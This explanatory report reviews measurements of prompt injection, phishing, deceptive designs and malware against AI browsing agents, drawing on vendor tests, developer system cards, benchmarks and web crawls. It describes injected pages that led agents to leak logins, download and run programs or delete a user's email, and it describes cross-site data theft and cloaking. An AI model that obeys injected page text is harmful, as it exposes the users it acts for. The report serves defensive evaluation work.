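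The user still had a chance to stop in this case, but with less information than usual, because they had not seen the sender's address or chosen to open the link. The agent had also treated the page as genuine. A test that counts only passwords typed by the agent would miss this kind of failure. Guardio does not say how many times it ran the bank scenario, and it includes no reply from Perplexity.

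These results show that Comet could fail in these ways in 2025, but not how often it did. The controlled experiments on deceptive designs give failure rates, but mostly for agents that researchers set up themselves.

### Very few tests involve malware

A deceptive download infects a computer only after an agent clicks a link, the file arrives, and someone or something runs it. The few published tests of products stop at different points in this sequence.

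In Guardio's third scenario, a fake message from a doctor's office linked to a page with a check that visitors were human and a prompt injection that people could not see. Comet clicked a button on the page, which downloaded a harmless file. Guardio calls this a drive-by download, but the attacks that Provos and colleagues measured in 2007 required only a visit, not a click. Guardio did not report running the file, so the test shows a click and a download rather than an infection. Guardio again does not say how many times it ran the test.

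In an earlier test, reported in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025), researchers placed a program on a deliberately suspicious website and used Reddit posts to lead agents there. Anthropic's Computer Use downloaded and ran the program in all 10 trials in which it reached the attacker's post. With only 10 trials, this result is consistent with a true rate as low as about 70%. It also doesn't measure how often the agent would find the post during ordinary use.

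The researchers could not measure a rate for MultiOn, a web-based agent, because the product went offline. In earlier trials it had downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF. Unlike Computer Use, which can operate a whole computer, an agent confined to a browser may be able to download a program but not start it. Both results date from February 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current products.

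In WebTrap Farm, Wu and colleagues also recorded downloads by two commercial agents, but their published rates combine downloads with other harmful actions. LayerX tested Atlas against "web vulnerabilities and phishing attacks" but did not report separate results for each, and recorded only whether the browser blocked them.

No published test appears to have measured how often a commercial browsing agent infects a computer with real malware. Researchers could adapt Provos and colleagues' method by letting the agent choose which pages to open in the virtual machine. They would also need to record the browser version, because drive-by downloads depend on flaws in that version.

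### Access to other websites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied seven browsers to see what an agent could reach if an attack succeeded. They tested the latest stable version of each by hand in late January and early February 2026. The table lists Atlas twice because its Agent Mode gave different results.

| Product | Reads a page embedded from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Typed when told to follow the page's instructions |
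|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data through an embedded page, an attacker needs an agent that can read content from both sites, can send that content elsewhere, and will follow injected instructions. The agents in the first four rows meet the first two conditions, but only Atlas in Agent Mode also followed the injected instructions.

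The researchers demonstrated the theft on Atlas in two directions. In one, the outer page took content from another site embedded in it. In the other, the embedded page took content from the page around it, as a malicious advert on an email site might do. They consider the second more worrying because websites usually stop other sites from embedding pages that contain private information, which limits the first.

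In the deliberately simple test of page instructions, the user asked the agent to do what the page said, and the researchers did not try to write a persuasive injection. Refusals by Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet are therefore only weak evidence that those products would resist a real attack. The Atlas results also do not show how likely it is that a stranger could take control of that browser.

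Some agents had other kinds of risky access. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the browser displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code in a page, including in content embedded from another site. Edge's agent could not read embedded pages, but it was the only one that freely read other open tabs from different sites.

An agent's memory can cause harm after the agent leaves a site. Near the end of the study, Comet combined facts from several test sites to answer a question about a fictional person. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing page with a false telephone number for a bank. The agent might recognise the page as fake but later forget where the number came from and repeat it. This would not require an injection, and a test that ended with the visit would not detect it.

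The researchers gave the browser makers more than 60 days' notice before publication. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a reasonable objection to calling the demonstration a full attack by a stranger, but how much the agent can access remains a problem. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and the researchers had productive exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, though the paper reports the weakness in how Microsoft's Edge handles tabs.

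### Tests of later versions

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested Comet and Atlas again in a study published in June 2026. Their test set, SOPBench, measures whether an agent carries private data from one site to another. The user asks the agent to complete a task on a page with private information, such as a bank account or an airline booking. The agent then does an ordinary task on a second site, which contains an injected request for that information. The researchers used artificial pages and data, and counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data on the second page.

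The test paired ten types of first site with five types of second site and ran each of the 50 pairings three times, for 150 runs per combination of product and model. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked data in 99 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked data in about 61 to 67% of runs, depending on which of three models it used. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the test gives no reason to prefer one of the models in Comet.

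The attacker's control over the page seems to have mattered more. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker could control the whole page. On copies of X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit, where an attacker would normally control only a post or message, it leaked data in 70 of 120 runs (58%).

Comet refused a basic instruction from a page in the University of Washington study, but in SOPBench, injections written to suit the page succeeded in almost two thirds of runs. The refusal was therefore weak evidence that Comet could resist other injections. The difference does not show that Comet became less secure, because the product and its models may have changed between the studies. The SOPBench rate is also not a worst case, because the researchers used automatically revised attacks only on open-source browsers, where they generally worked better than unrevised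 ones.

Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, a 2026 follow-up on Comet, also found that an agent could fall for a revised version of a page it had first refused. Comet recognised a crude phishing page and warned the user. Guardio then used an automated system to revise the page in response to the agent's objections. On the fourth version, less than four minutes after the start, Comet entered login details and submitted a form. Guardio describes only one such run, so the result shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it succeeds or how long it usually takes.

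In June 2026, LayerX published a test of five AI browsers (Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. A malicious page manipulated the agents into ignoring their safety rules, and all six tools leaked test login details. LayerX does not state how many times it tried each product or how often the attack failed, so the result does not show that the attack always works.

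LayerX reported the problem to Perplexity and OpenAI in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. It says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, and the makers of the other three browsers did not respond. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, relays LayerX's account and says the magazine asked the vendors for comment, but includes no replies from them. The reporting dates mean that LayerX found the problem in Perplexity's and OpenAI's products about eight months before publication, and in Anthropic's at least five months before.

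A fix for one attack may leave others open. In August 2026, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated another attack on Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge, as Callahan reported for the news site Forkast. The user only had to visit a compromised page, though the demonstration did not show how often the attack would succeed. Some vendors declined to patch it.

LayerX does not appear to have repeated its phishing test on later versions of Comet, Genspark or Atlas. The blocking rates of 6 to 7% therefore apply to the 2025 versions, and a single update to a browser or its blocklist could have changed that browser's rate since.

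## What AI developers report from their own tests

The developer of an AI browser can switch off its filters and see which model answered, which outside testers cannot do. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results. In a browser test from September 2026, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 with all its safeguards on, and 2.64% succeeded with them off. However, Anthropic developed the attacks on an older model, and in a related test on coding tasks, a stronger attacker did far better.

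### The browser test for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and safety, describes a test that uses 110 environments Anthropic kept out of training. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic generated the attacks by testing against Claude Opus 4.7, then applied them to newer models with ten attempts per environment. It chose environments in which the agent always encounters the injection, and a program checks whether the injection worked.

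The agent ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser. Anthropic tested the agent with the extra safeguards off and in "auto mode", which combines detectors called probes, which scan what the agent reads for likely injections, with a classifier that reviews each action before it runs and blocks dangerous ones.

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, safeguards off | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
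|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Even if Anthropic had drawn the 110 scenarios at random from a larger set, finding no successful attacks among them would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of the larger set.

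The "safeguards off" columns measure the model itself, in a version users never get, because Cowork always runs the probes. The auto mode columns measure the product at its strongest setting. Without auto mode, Cowork runs the probes but not the classifier, and Anthropic gives no browser result for that combination.

The figures above describe the predecessor of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is more cautious, reporting that the model did similarly or better on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

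### One attempt or many

The rate per attempt is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, so it can rise but not fall as the attacker makes more attempts. With safeguards off, Fable 5.1's rates are 2.64% per attempt and 9.1% per scenario.

If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the same calculation as for the repeated attacks in BrowseSafe++ would predict the second rate from the first:

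1 − 0.9736¹⁰ ≈ 23.5%

The measured 9.1% is much lower than the assumption predicts, so the assumption is wrong. All 29 successful attempts fell in ten of the 110 scenarios, an average of nearly three in each.

Other published results show the same pattern. The Decoder reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 on computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. The rates below are for models without additional safeguards, except those for Opus 4.5, which come from what The Decoder describes as attacks on the model's safeguards.

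| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| Fable 5, browser | 6.04% | 10 | 46.4% | 16.4% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.5, the success rate predicted from a single attempt is fairly close at ten attempts but far too high at 100. The attack succeeds early in the easy cases, so further attempts mostly go into cases where it rarely or never works. If a developer publishes only a single-attempt rate, readers therefore cannot work out what a persistent attacker could achieve.

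Models can also rank differently on the per-attempt and per-scenario rates. In Anthropic's September test of computer use, with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, Fable 5.1 followed two injections, in different scenarios, while Opus 5 followed five, all in the same scenario. Opus 5 therefore did worse per attempt but better per scenario, though Anthropic rightly treats a gap this small as noise.

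An average success rate over all scenarios understates the danger from an attacker who can choose among them. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At the average rate of 2.64%, about 26 agents without safeguards would follow it. But an attacker who had tested several emails in advance would send the one that worked best. In the ten scenarios where Fable 5.1 failed at least once, 29% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, about 290 agents would follow the email.

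### How the test has changed since August 2025

Anthropic published its first figures in August 2025, when it launched its Chrome extension as a pilot. In its 123 test cases, which covered 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, according to the news report *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. In one case, Claude deleted the user's messages after reading an email that presented this as tidying the mailbox.

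The ninefold difference between 23.6% and Fable 5.1's 2.64% doesn't measure improvement in the models alone, because the test changed too. By November 2025, Anthropic was using an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. Anthropic later reran the evaluation it had first developed for the pilot. Its 2026 announcement of the full release, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, reports that no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without probes and classifiers.

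Some of that fall may come from a change in scoring. The model that had graded the November results was no longer available, so Anthropic switched to a more capable grading system and reviewed successful attacks by hand. It says the new system produces fewer false positives, which would lower the measured rate even if the agents behaved as before. Anthropic also let the models reason at length before acting, which it had not done in the November runs.

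Anthropic retired the test because every new model passed it, so it could not show which was safer, and brought in stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. With safeguards off, 17.6% of the new attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Opus 5. This drop of nearly four fifths is better evidence of progress than the drop from 23.6%, because both models faced the same test. It is uncertain how far the gain extends to unfamiliar attacks, because Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of attacks that worked on earlier models, and the test attacks may resemble some of those.

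Anthropic reports a rate of 3.8% for Opus 5 in the announcement and 2.09% in the September system card, and doesn't explain the difference in either. The announcement's figure excludes attacks that never reached the model. For the system card, Anthropic selected environments where every attack reached the model.

### What the safeguards add

Opus 5 alone has not solved prompt injection in browsers. In September, attacks succeeded against it in seven of 110 scenarios with safeguards off, and the perfect score that month was for the model with auto mode on. The Decoder's launch coverage suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem, because no attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios.

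In that test, auto mode cut the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 18 to 1 for Fable 5 and from 10 to 0 for Fable 5.1. The results do not separate the effect of the probes from that of the action classifier. In the Chrome announcement, Anthropic reported that its strongest safeguards from November 2025 lowered the new attacks' success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. It has since retrained the probes and added the classifier.

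Anthropic tested the probes by themselves on coding tasks, using Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The rates below are per attempt, with the models' extended reasoning on.

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
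|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes stopped about four fifths of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attacks on Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. A safeguard's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

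The choice of attacker affected the results even more than the probes did. Without probes, switching to a stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. The same switch moved Opus 5 from less vulnerable than Fable 5.1 to more vulnerable, although neither model had changed. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

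Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, since the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and can try 200 times without anyone noticing. That is a fair point about the absolute rates. Anthropic also warns in the same system card that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and its browser test replays attacks developed on an older model. The zero result in the browser test therefore shows only that auto mode stops those attacks. Stronger attacks written for Fable 5.1 might succeed more often, as happened in the coding test.

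Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless actions in the browser test, so it is unclear how much the blocking hinders users. Chen and colleagues measured this effect for their own detector and found that it lowered an agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks.

### When an older model takes over

In the browser test of Fable 5.1, 21 of the 29 successful attacks worked against an older Claude model that was answering in its place. Anthropic runs separate filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and the older model answers when one of them blocks a request. This happened in 16% of the browser attempts.

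| Model that answered | Approximate attempts | Successful attacks | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 924 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 121 | 20 | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 55 | 1 | 2% |

The filters do not pick requests at random, so Opus 4.8 may have received harder cases. Still, the coding results show the same pattern. With the stronger attacker and no probes, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 occurred in a request handled by the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filters were meant to guard against malicious users, but they had made the product easier for malicious websites to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

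An outside tester would have attributed all 29 failures to Fable 5.1. That count would be right for measuring users' exposure, since they are exposed to whichever model answers, but it would not have revealed the cause. Some errors are also hard to find from outside. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled in earlier system cards as having extended reasoning off had used it, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in the September card.

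### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to attack other models. In an August 2026 update, direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Injections in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

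For Sol, the second rate is about 75 times the first, so a claim about "prompt injection" means little unless the developer specifies the kind. The rates for outside content are averages over OpenAI's test environments, where that content can include emails, files and code as well as web pages. The averages therefore do not measure browsing specifically and cannot be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.

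OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injections than Sol and says it also tested the model in realistic browsing settings. In a revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It advised reading those results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The same caution makes sense for injection tests, because a model that recognises an artificial website may be more careful there than on a real one.

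Google's method gives the attacker less knowledge of the target than Anthropic's does. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attackers that refine an injection meant to extract a user's sensitive information. Google then tests the injection on many conversations that the attacker has no knowledge of. This resembles an attack by someone who posts text on a public page for any agent to read. Shade was trained on the test scenarios, which makes it closer to an attacker who can rehearse against one particular target.

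Google also has early evidence that defences work less well against attackers who adapt to them. SecurityWeek, covering Google's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more often against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. The later Gemini 2.5 was more resilient.

Google assumes that a model reading untrusted pages is inherently vulnerable. In its Chrome agent, a second model, which does not receive untrusted content, vets each action the agent proposes. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task and asks the user to confirm critical steps. An injection cannot address the second model directly, but the second model could still approve a harmful action that looks like part of the user's task.

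### A benchmark with government involvement

The closest thing to an independent comparison is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan runs the tests itself, but built the benchmark with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The attacks were chosen because they worked on many models. The benchmark covers coding, software tools and computer use, but has no separate browser category.

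| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1's few failures were mostly in computer use, the category most like browsing, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection safeguards, so those safeguards cannot explain Claude's lead. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have had safeguards.

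Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse because participants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets. Gray Swan also supplies the attack software for Anthropic's own tests, so it is not a fully independent evaluator.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported rates of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. The September card lists 4.8% and 6.5% for the same two models. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had begun to include answers from older models that take over blocked requests. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's 4.8% on the same version, but only 50% lower than the earlier 2.0%.

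### Attacks in real use

Developers are in the best position to count the attacks their agents meet in real use. Anthropic adds attacks from "real-world monitoring" to its training library, so it must detect some, but it does not say how many in the Chrome announcement. It reports that it checked every successful attack in its browser test by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, but outsiders cannot check that judgement without the scenarios.

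TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages likewise describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a deployed product. BrowseSafe++ uses pages from real browsing but doesn't give the total needed to calculate a rate. No developer appears to have published both how many injections its browsing agent encountered in a given period and how many it followed.

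## What crawls and test sets leave out

Without counts from developers, researchers have to estimate exposure from collections that each cover only part of the web. The table below compares four kinds of source: the Common Crawl search by Khodayari and colleagues, Palo Alto Networks' telemetry, the pages a deployed browser agent read for BrowseSafe++, and constructed benchmarks such as WASP, StakeBench and WebTrap Farm.

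| | Common Crawl | Security telemetry | BrowseSafe++ | Constructed benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 | Not published (report from March 2026) | September 2025 to September 2026 | Fixed when researchers write the cases |
| Kind of site | Public pages, little social media | Pages that security products recorded | Twelve kinds, including email and shared documents | Copies or artificial sites, often shops and forums |
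| Language | Any page, but mainly English search phrases | Not published | Dozens of languages, with 89% of injections in English | Few have multilingual cases |
| Page representation | The server's original response | Page code, including scripts | HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree and screenshot | Whatever the tested agent uses |
| Kind of harm | Injections | Injections | Injections | Injections, deceptive designs, scams, some downloads |
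| Selection rule | One of 3,963 phrases, then human review | The company's own detection, with no published rule | A classifier or text patterns, then a vote by language models | The researchers' choice |

The largest omission is in the row on harm. The three collections from the real web count only injections, so they don't measure how often agents encounter deceptive designs, ordinary scams or malware. In WebTrap Farm, agents fell for deceptive designs about as often as they followed injections, so a low injection count is weak evidence that agents rarely encounter harmful pages.

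Constructed benchmarks include these other harms, but in proportions that the researchers chose. Wu and colleagues spread their web attacks evenly across goals, methods and types of wording, which helps in comparing agents but does not match the mix on the web. As an invented example, an agent might follow 40% of injections meant to steal data and 2% of those meant to make it produce nonsense. A test with equal numbers of each would give an attack success rate of 21%. The crawl found 13 attempts at data theft and 8,894 disruptive injections, and the same agent would follow about 2% of that mix.

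### Pages that a crawler never receives

Common Crawl's crawler has no accounts, so its archive leaves out inboxes, private documents and most social media feeds. Their absence probably lowers the measured injection rate, because strangers can write on many of the missing pages. BrowseSafe++ fills some of the gap, but unevenly. Of its 32,187 captured pages, 624 are social feeds and only 69 are checkout pages, where an agent might spend money.

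Other pages are missing because their sites refuse the crawler. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from popular sites in October 2026 under the names of several AI programs and compared the responses with what a Chrome browser received. Of 4,705 sites, 25.3% refused requests made under the name of Common Crawl's crawler.

Sites probably refuse the real crawler less often, because the researchers sent these requests from their own network, and sites often distrust a visitor that uses a crawler's name without proof. Anthropic's own page-fetching service, for example, retrieved 77% of 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to the researchers' imitation of it. Refusals could bias the injection rate in either direction, because site owners who block AI crawlers have less need to deter them with injections but may be more inclined to try.

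Common Crawl stores the server's first response without running the page's scripts. An agent in a real browser reads the page after the scripts have run, so it can encounter adverts, comments and injections that are not in the archive. In real cases found by Palo Alto Networks, a separate script file contained an instruction to buy a subscription, and a page selling "military glasses" assembled some of its injections in the browser. A count based on the crawl therefore misses some injections that browser agents can encounter, but it also includes injections in headers and programmers' comments, which many of those agents never receive.

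Phrase searches also miss words inside images, which Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge may understate the risk to agents that use screenshots. BrowseSafe++ includes screenshots, but each one shows an injection that Chen and colleagues had stored as text and placed in the page's HTML. An injection that existed only in a photograph would probably be missing from both collections.

### Unfamiliar wording and other languages

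In the crawl, 99% of injections were written to replace the model's task outright. BrowseSafe++, which did not rely only on fixed text patterns, has a more varied mix. Explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions account for 4,180 of its 38,675 attacked pages (11%), fewer than attempts to give the model a new role (9,672) or instructions in several stages (8,578).

This comparison suggests that the injections in the crawl look so alike partly because of how the researchers searched for them. It does not mean that the crawl missed 89% of injections, because these categories do not match the crawl's exactly and the crawl's search phrases also covered role changes.

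BrowseSafe++ has a similar weakness, because language models voted on which captured pages to include. Chen and colleagues label 96% of the injections as explicit in style, 3% as indirect and 1% as stealthy. Models are less likely to vote for pages with subtle injections, so these shares probably understate how common such injections are.

The mix of injections also changes over time. Attempts to give the model a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct captured injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Changes in the product's classifier or users could explain some of this rise, but a phrase list from 2025 may still match a smaller share of newer injections.

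English search phrases can find many injections on pages in other languages, so language is a smaller gap than the mix of page languages suggests. English appears in 34,457 BrowseSafe++ injections, or 89%. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, and most of these are English injections on pages in another language. Russian appears on 3,210 pages but in only 708 injections, and Japanese on 840 pages but in only 85.

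If the open web had the same mix, and the crawl missed every injection without any English, the corrected rate would be:

8 per million ÷ 0.89 ≈ 9 per million

That correction is small, but the detectors behind BrowseSafe++ may recognise English injections more reliably than those in other languages, and the pages reflect the languages of one product's users. Either could make the true share in other languages higher.

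The mismatch may also make detectors look better than they are. A detector trained on Japanese pages with English text inserted in them could learn to treat the change of language as a warning sign, which would be missing if an attacker wrote in Japanese.

There is much less evidence on how agents respond to injections in languages other than English. Chen and colleagues compare their test set with nine earlier ones, only two of which include multilingual cases. Both measure detection rather than what an agent does during a task.

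### Where on the page injections sit

Khodayari et al. and Palo Alto Networks both found more hidden injections than visible ones. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari et al. found are in parts of a page that browsers never display. In Palo Alto Networks' data, visible text is the largest single category, at 37.8%, but the various categories of concealed text add up to 51.6%.

HTTP headers account for much of the remaining difference. The academic study found 7,887 of its 15,387 injections in headers, a category Palo Alto Networks does not list. Of the other 7,500 injections, 2,892 (39%) are also in places that browsers never display, such as comments and structured data.

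The extra searches through Censys and Shodan only partly explain the high header count. In Common Crawl alone, at least 5,408 of 12,075 injections (45%) were in headers.

The academic study found little visible text even when injections in headers are excluded. In January 2026, the researchers could still check 2,939 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, and 236 of those (8%) were visible. If the same share of all 4,608 were visible, the total would be about 370, or 5% of the injections outside headers. The security company's figure is more than seven times that.

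Part of this gap may come from how each team defined "visible". Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Many people can read pale grey text that falls below that ratio. Of the 2,703 injections the team classed as hidden, 2,397 failed the contrast check and 1,358 had lettering no more than one pixel high, which nobody could read.

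The published counts limit how large this effect can be. If every hidden injection without tiny lettering were readable, 1,345 more would count as visible, and the visible share of injections outside headers would be about 33%, close to the security company's 37.8%. The true share is probably well below 33%, because many injections combined several forms of concealment. Differences in definition could therefore explain anything from a little to most of the remaining gap.

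The choice of pages probably also explains some of it, since security products concentrate on malicious sites. Palo Alto Networks does not publish the totals needed to measure this effect.

BrowseSafe++ cannot settle the disagreement because the positions of its injections partly reflect how Chen and colleagues built the test set. About 90% of the injections are in paragraphs, user posts, shared documents, messages or code repositories, but the team moved injections that did not appear in all four page representations.

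### Pages that only AI agents receive

Cloaking means serving different versions of a page to different visitors. Spammers have long used it to show search engines a misleading page. A person who clicked on the search result could notice the difference, but someone who relies on an AI agent may read only its answer.

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a demonstration on websites that the security company built itself. It reports that the sites gave Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity different content from what human visitors saw. On one site, according to CyberScoop, people saw an ordinary professional biography of a fictional designer, while AI crawlers received a version full of negative comments. The demonstration showed that cloaking could mislead these products, but it gave no evidence that anyone was using it against them.

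An ordinary crawl would miss a site that uses cloaking to show harmful text only to a particular agent. The crawler visits under its own identity and stores whatever page it receives, so the archive contains only the harmless version, and even a perfect detector would find nothing in it. Cloaking can therefore only make a crawl's count of harmful pages too low.

To look for cloaking in use, Chen, Chen and Karray visited each page under 15 other identities, most of them the names of AI programs or other bots, between two visits as Chrome. They added a third Chrome visit at a random point to measure how much pages change on their own. Correcting for this natural variation cut the share of sites flagged by chance from 7.2% to 0.9%, and the comparison still found 97% of the differences they had planted on test pages.

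When requests used ChatGPT's name, 74% of sites returned the same page they sent to Chrome, 21% refused the request and 5% returned an altered page. Most of the alterations were not aimed at AI, since 2.9% of sites also altered the page for an invented research bot. These sites typically sent a shorter or simpler version to any visitor that did not look like a browser.

After the researchers reviewed the suspicious text by hand, only four sites remained that addressed AI systems in text they did not send to Chrome. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in its pages for AI programs, but not in the pages it sent to Chrome or to requests using the name of Google's search crawler. This is clear evidence of commercial cloaking on a popular site, but the text did not try to steal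 data or take control of an agent.

The rate of four sites in 4,705, about one in 1,200, is good evidence that cloaking by name is uncommon on popular sites, but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. The researchers tested at most three pages per site, skipped login and shopping-cart pages, and compared only text. They also could not send requests from an AI company's own network, so they would have missed text that sites show only to agents whose identity they have verified. An attacker targeting a particular victim would also have little need for a popular site.

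A search for phrases typical of text addressed to AI matched pages on 77 sites, and 76 of them served the same text to Chrome. The search found only one of the four cloaked cases, and the researchers found the other three by reading the pages. A crawler that visited under several names would still miss many such cases if it relied on a phrase list.

A search of ordinary web pages would also miss material that some sites publish separately for AI systems. When Chen, Chen and Karray requested Markdown versions of pages, 19 sites addressed AI systems in them, and three of these sites tried to influence the model. About 70 sites used their llms.txt file to tell models how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend.

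Andrews's company found only two injection attempts in its scan of llms.txt files, probably because a request to recommend a product may not count as an injection. Such a request can still affect the user. In tests with six open models, answers matched what a site wanted more often when its file included the request, even after the researchers told the models to treat retrieved text as untrusted.

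### Live sites and copies

A copied website lets researchers repeat a test under identical conditions, but it doesn't block any agents. Of the 1,028 live sites that Chen, Chen and Karray could reach in every configuration, 19.3% refused a full browser that was ordinary except that it identified itself as ChatGPT. Researchers often use automated browsers without a visible window, and 12.9% of the sites refused these even when they identified themselves as Chrome. Tests on copies will therefore tend to overstate how often an agent reaches a harmful page, unless sites with such pages block agents less often than other sites do.

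Access also depends on where the agent connects from. 21.2% of sites refused requests sent under ChatGPT's name from a university network, compared with 11.9% from a data centre, although the second figure covers only the homepages of a smaller sample. A company running its agents in the cloud and a researcher repeating the test on campus could therefore encounter different pages.

Live pages can change between visits, which adds random variation that saved copies avoid. In one experiment, models answered questions about two versions of the same page, captured in ordinary Chrome visits a minute or two apart. In up to 25% of comparisons, the answers differed in ways that would matter to a user. Researchers who compare one visit to a harmful page with one visit to a clean page could therefore mistake a routine update for the effect of an attack.

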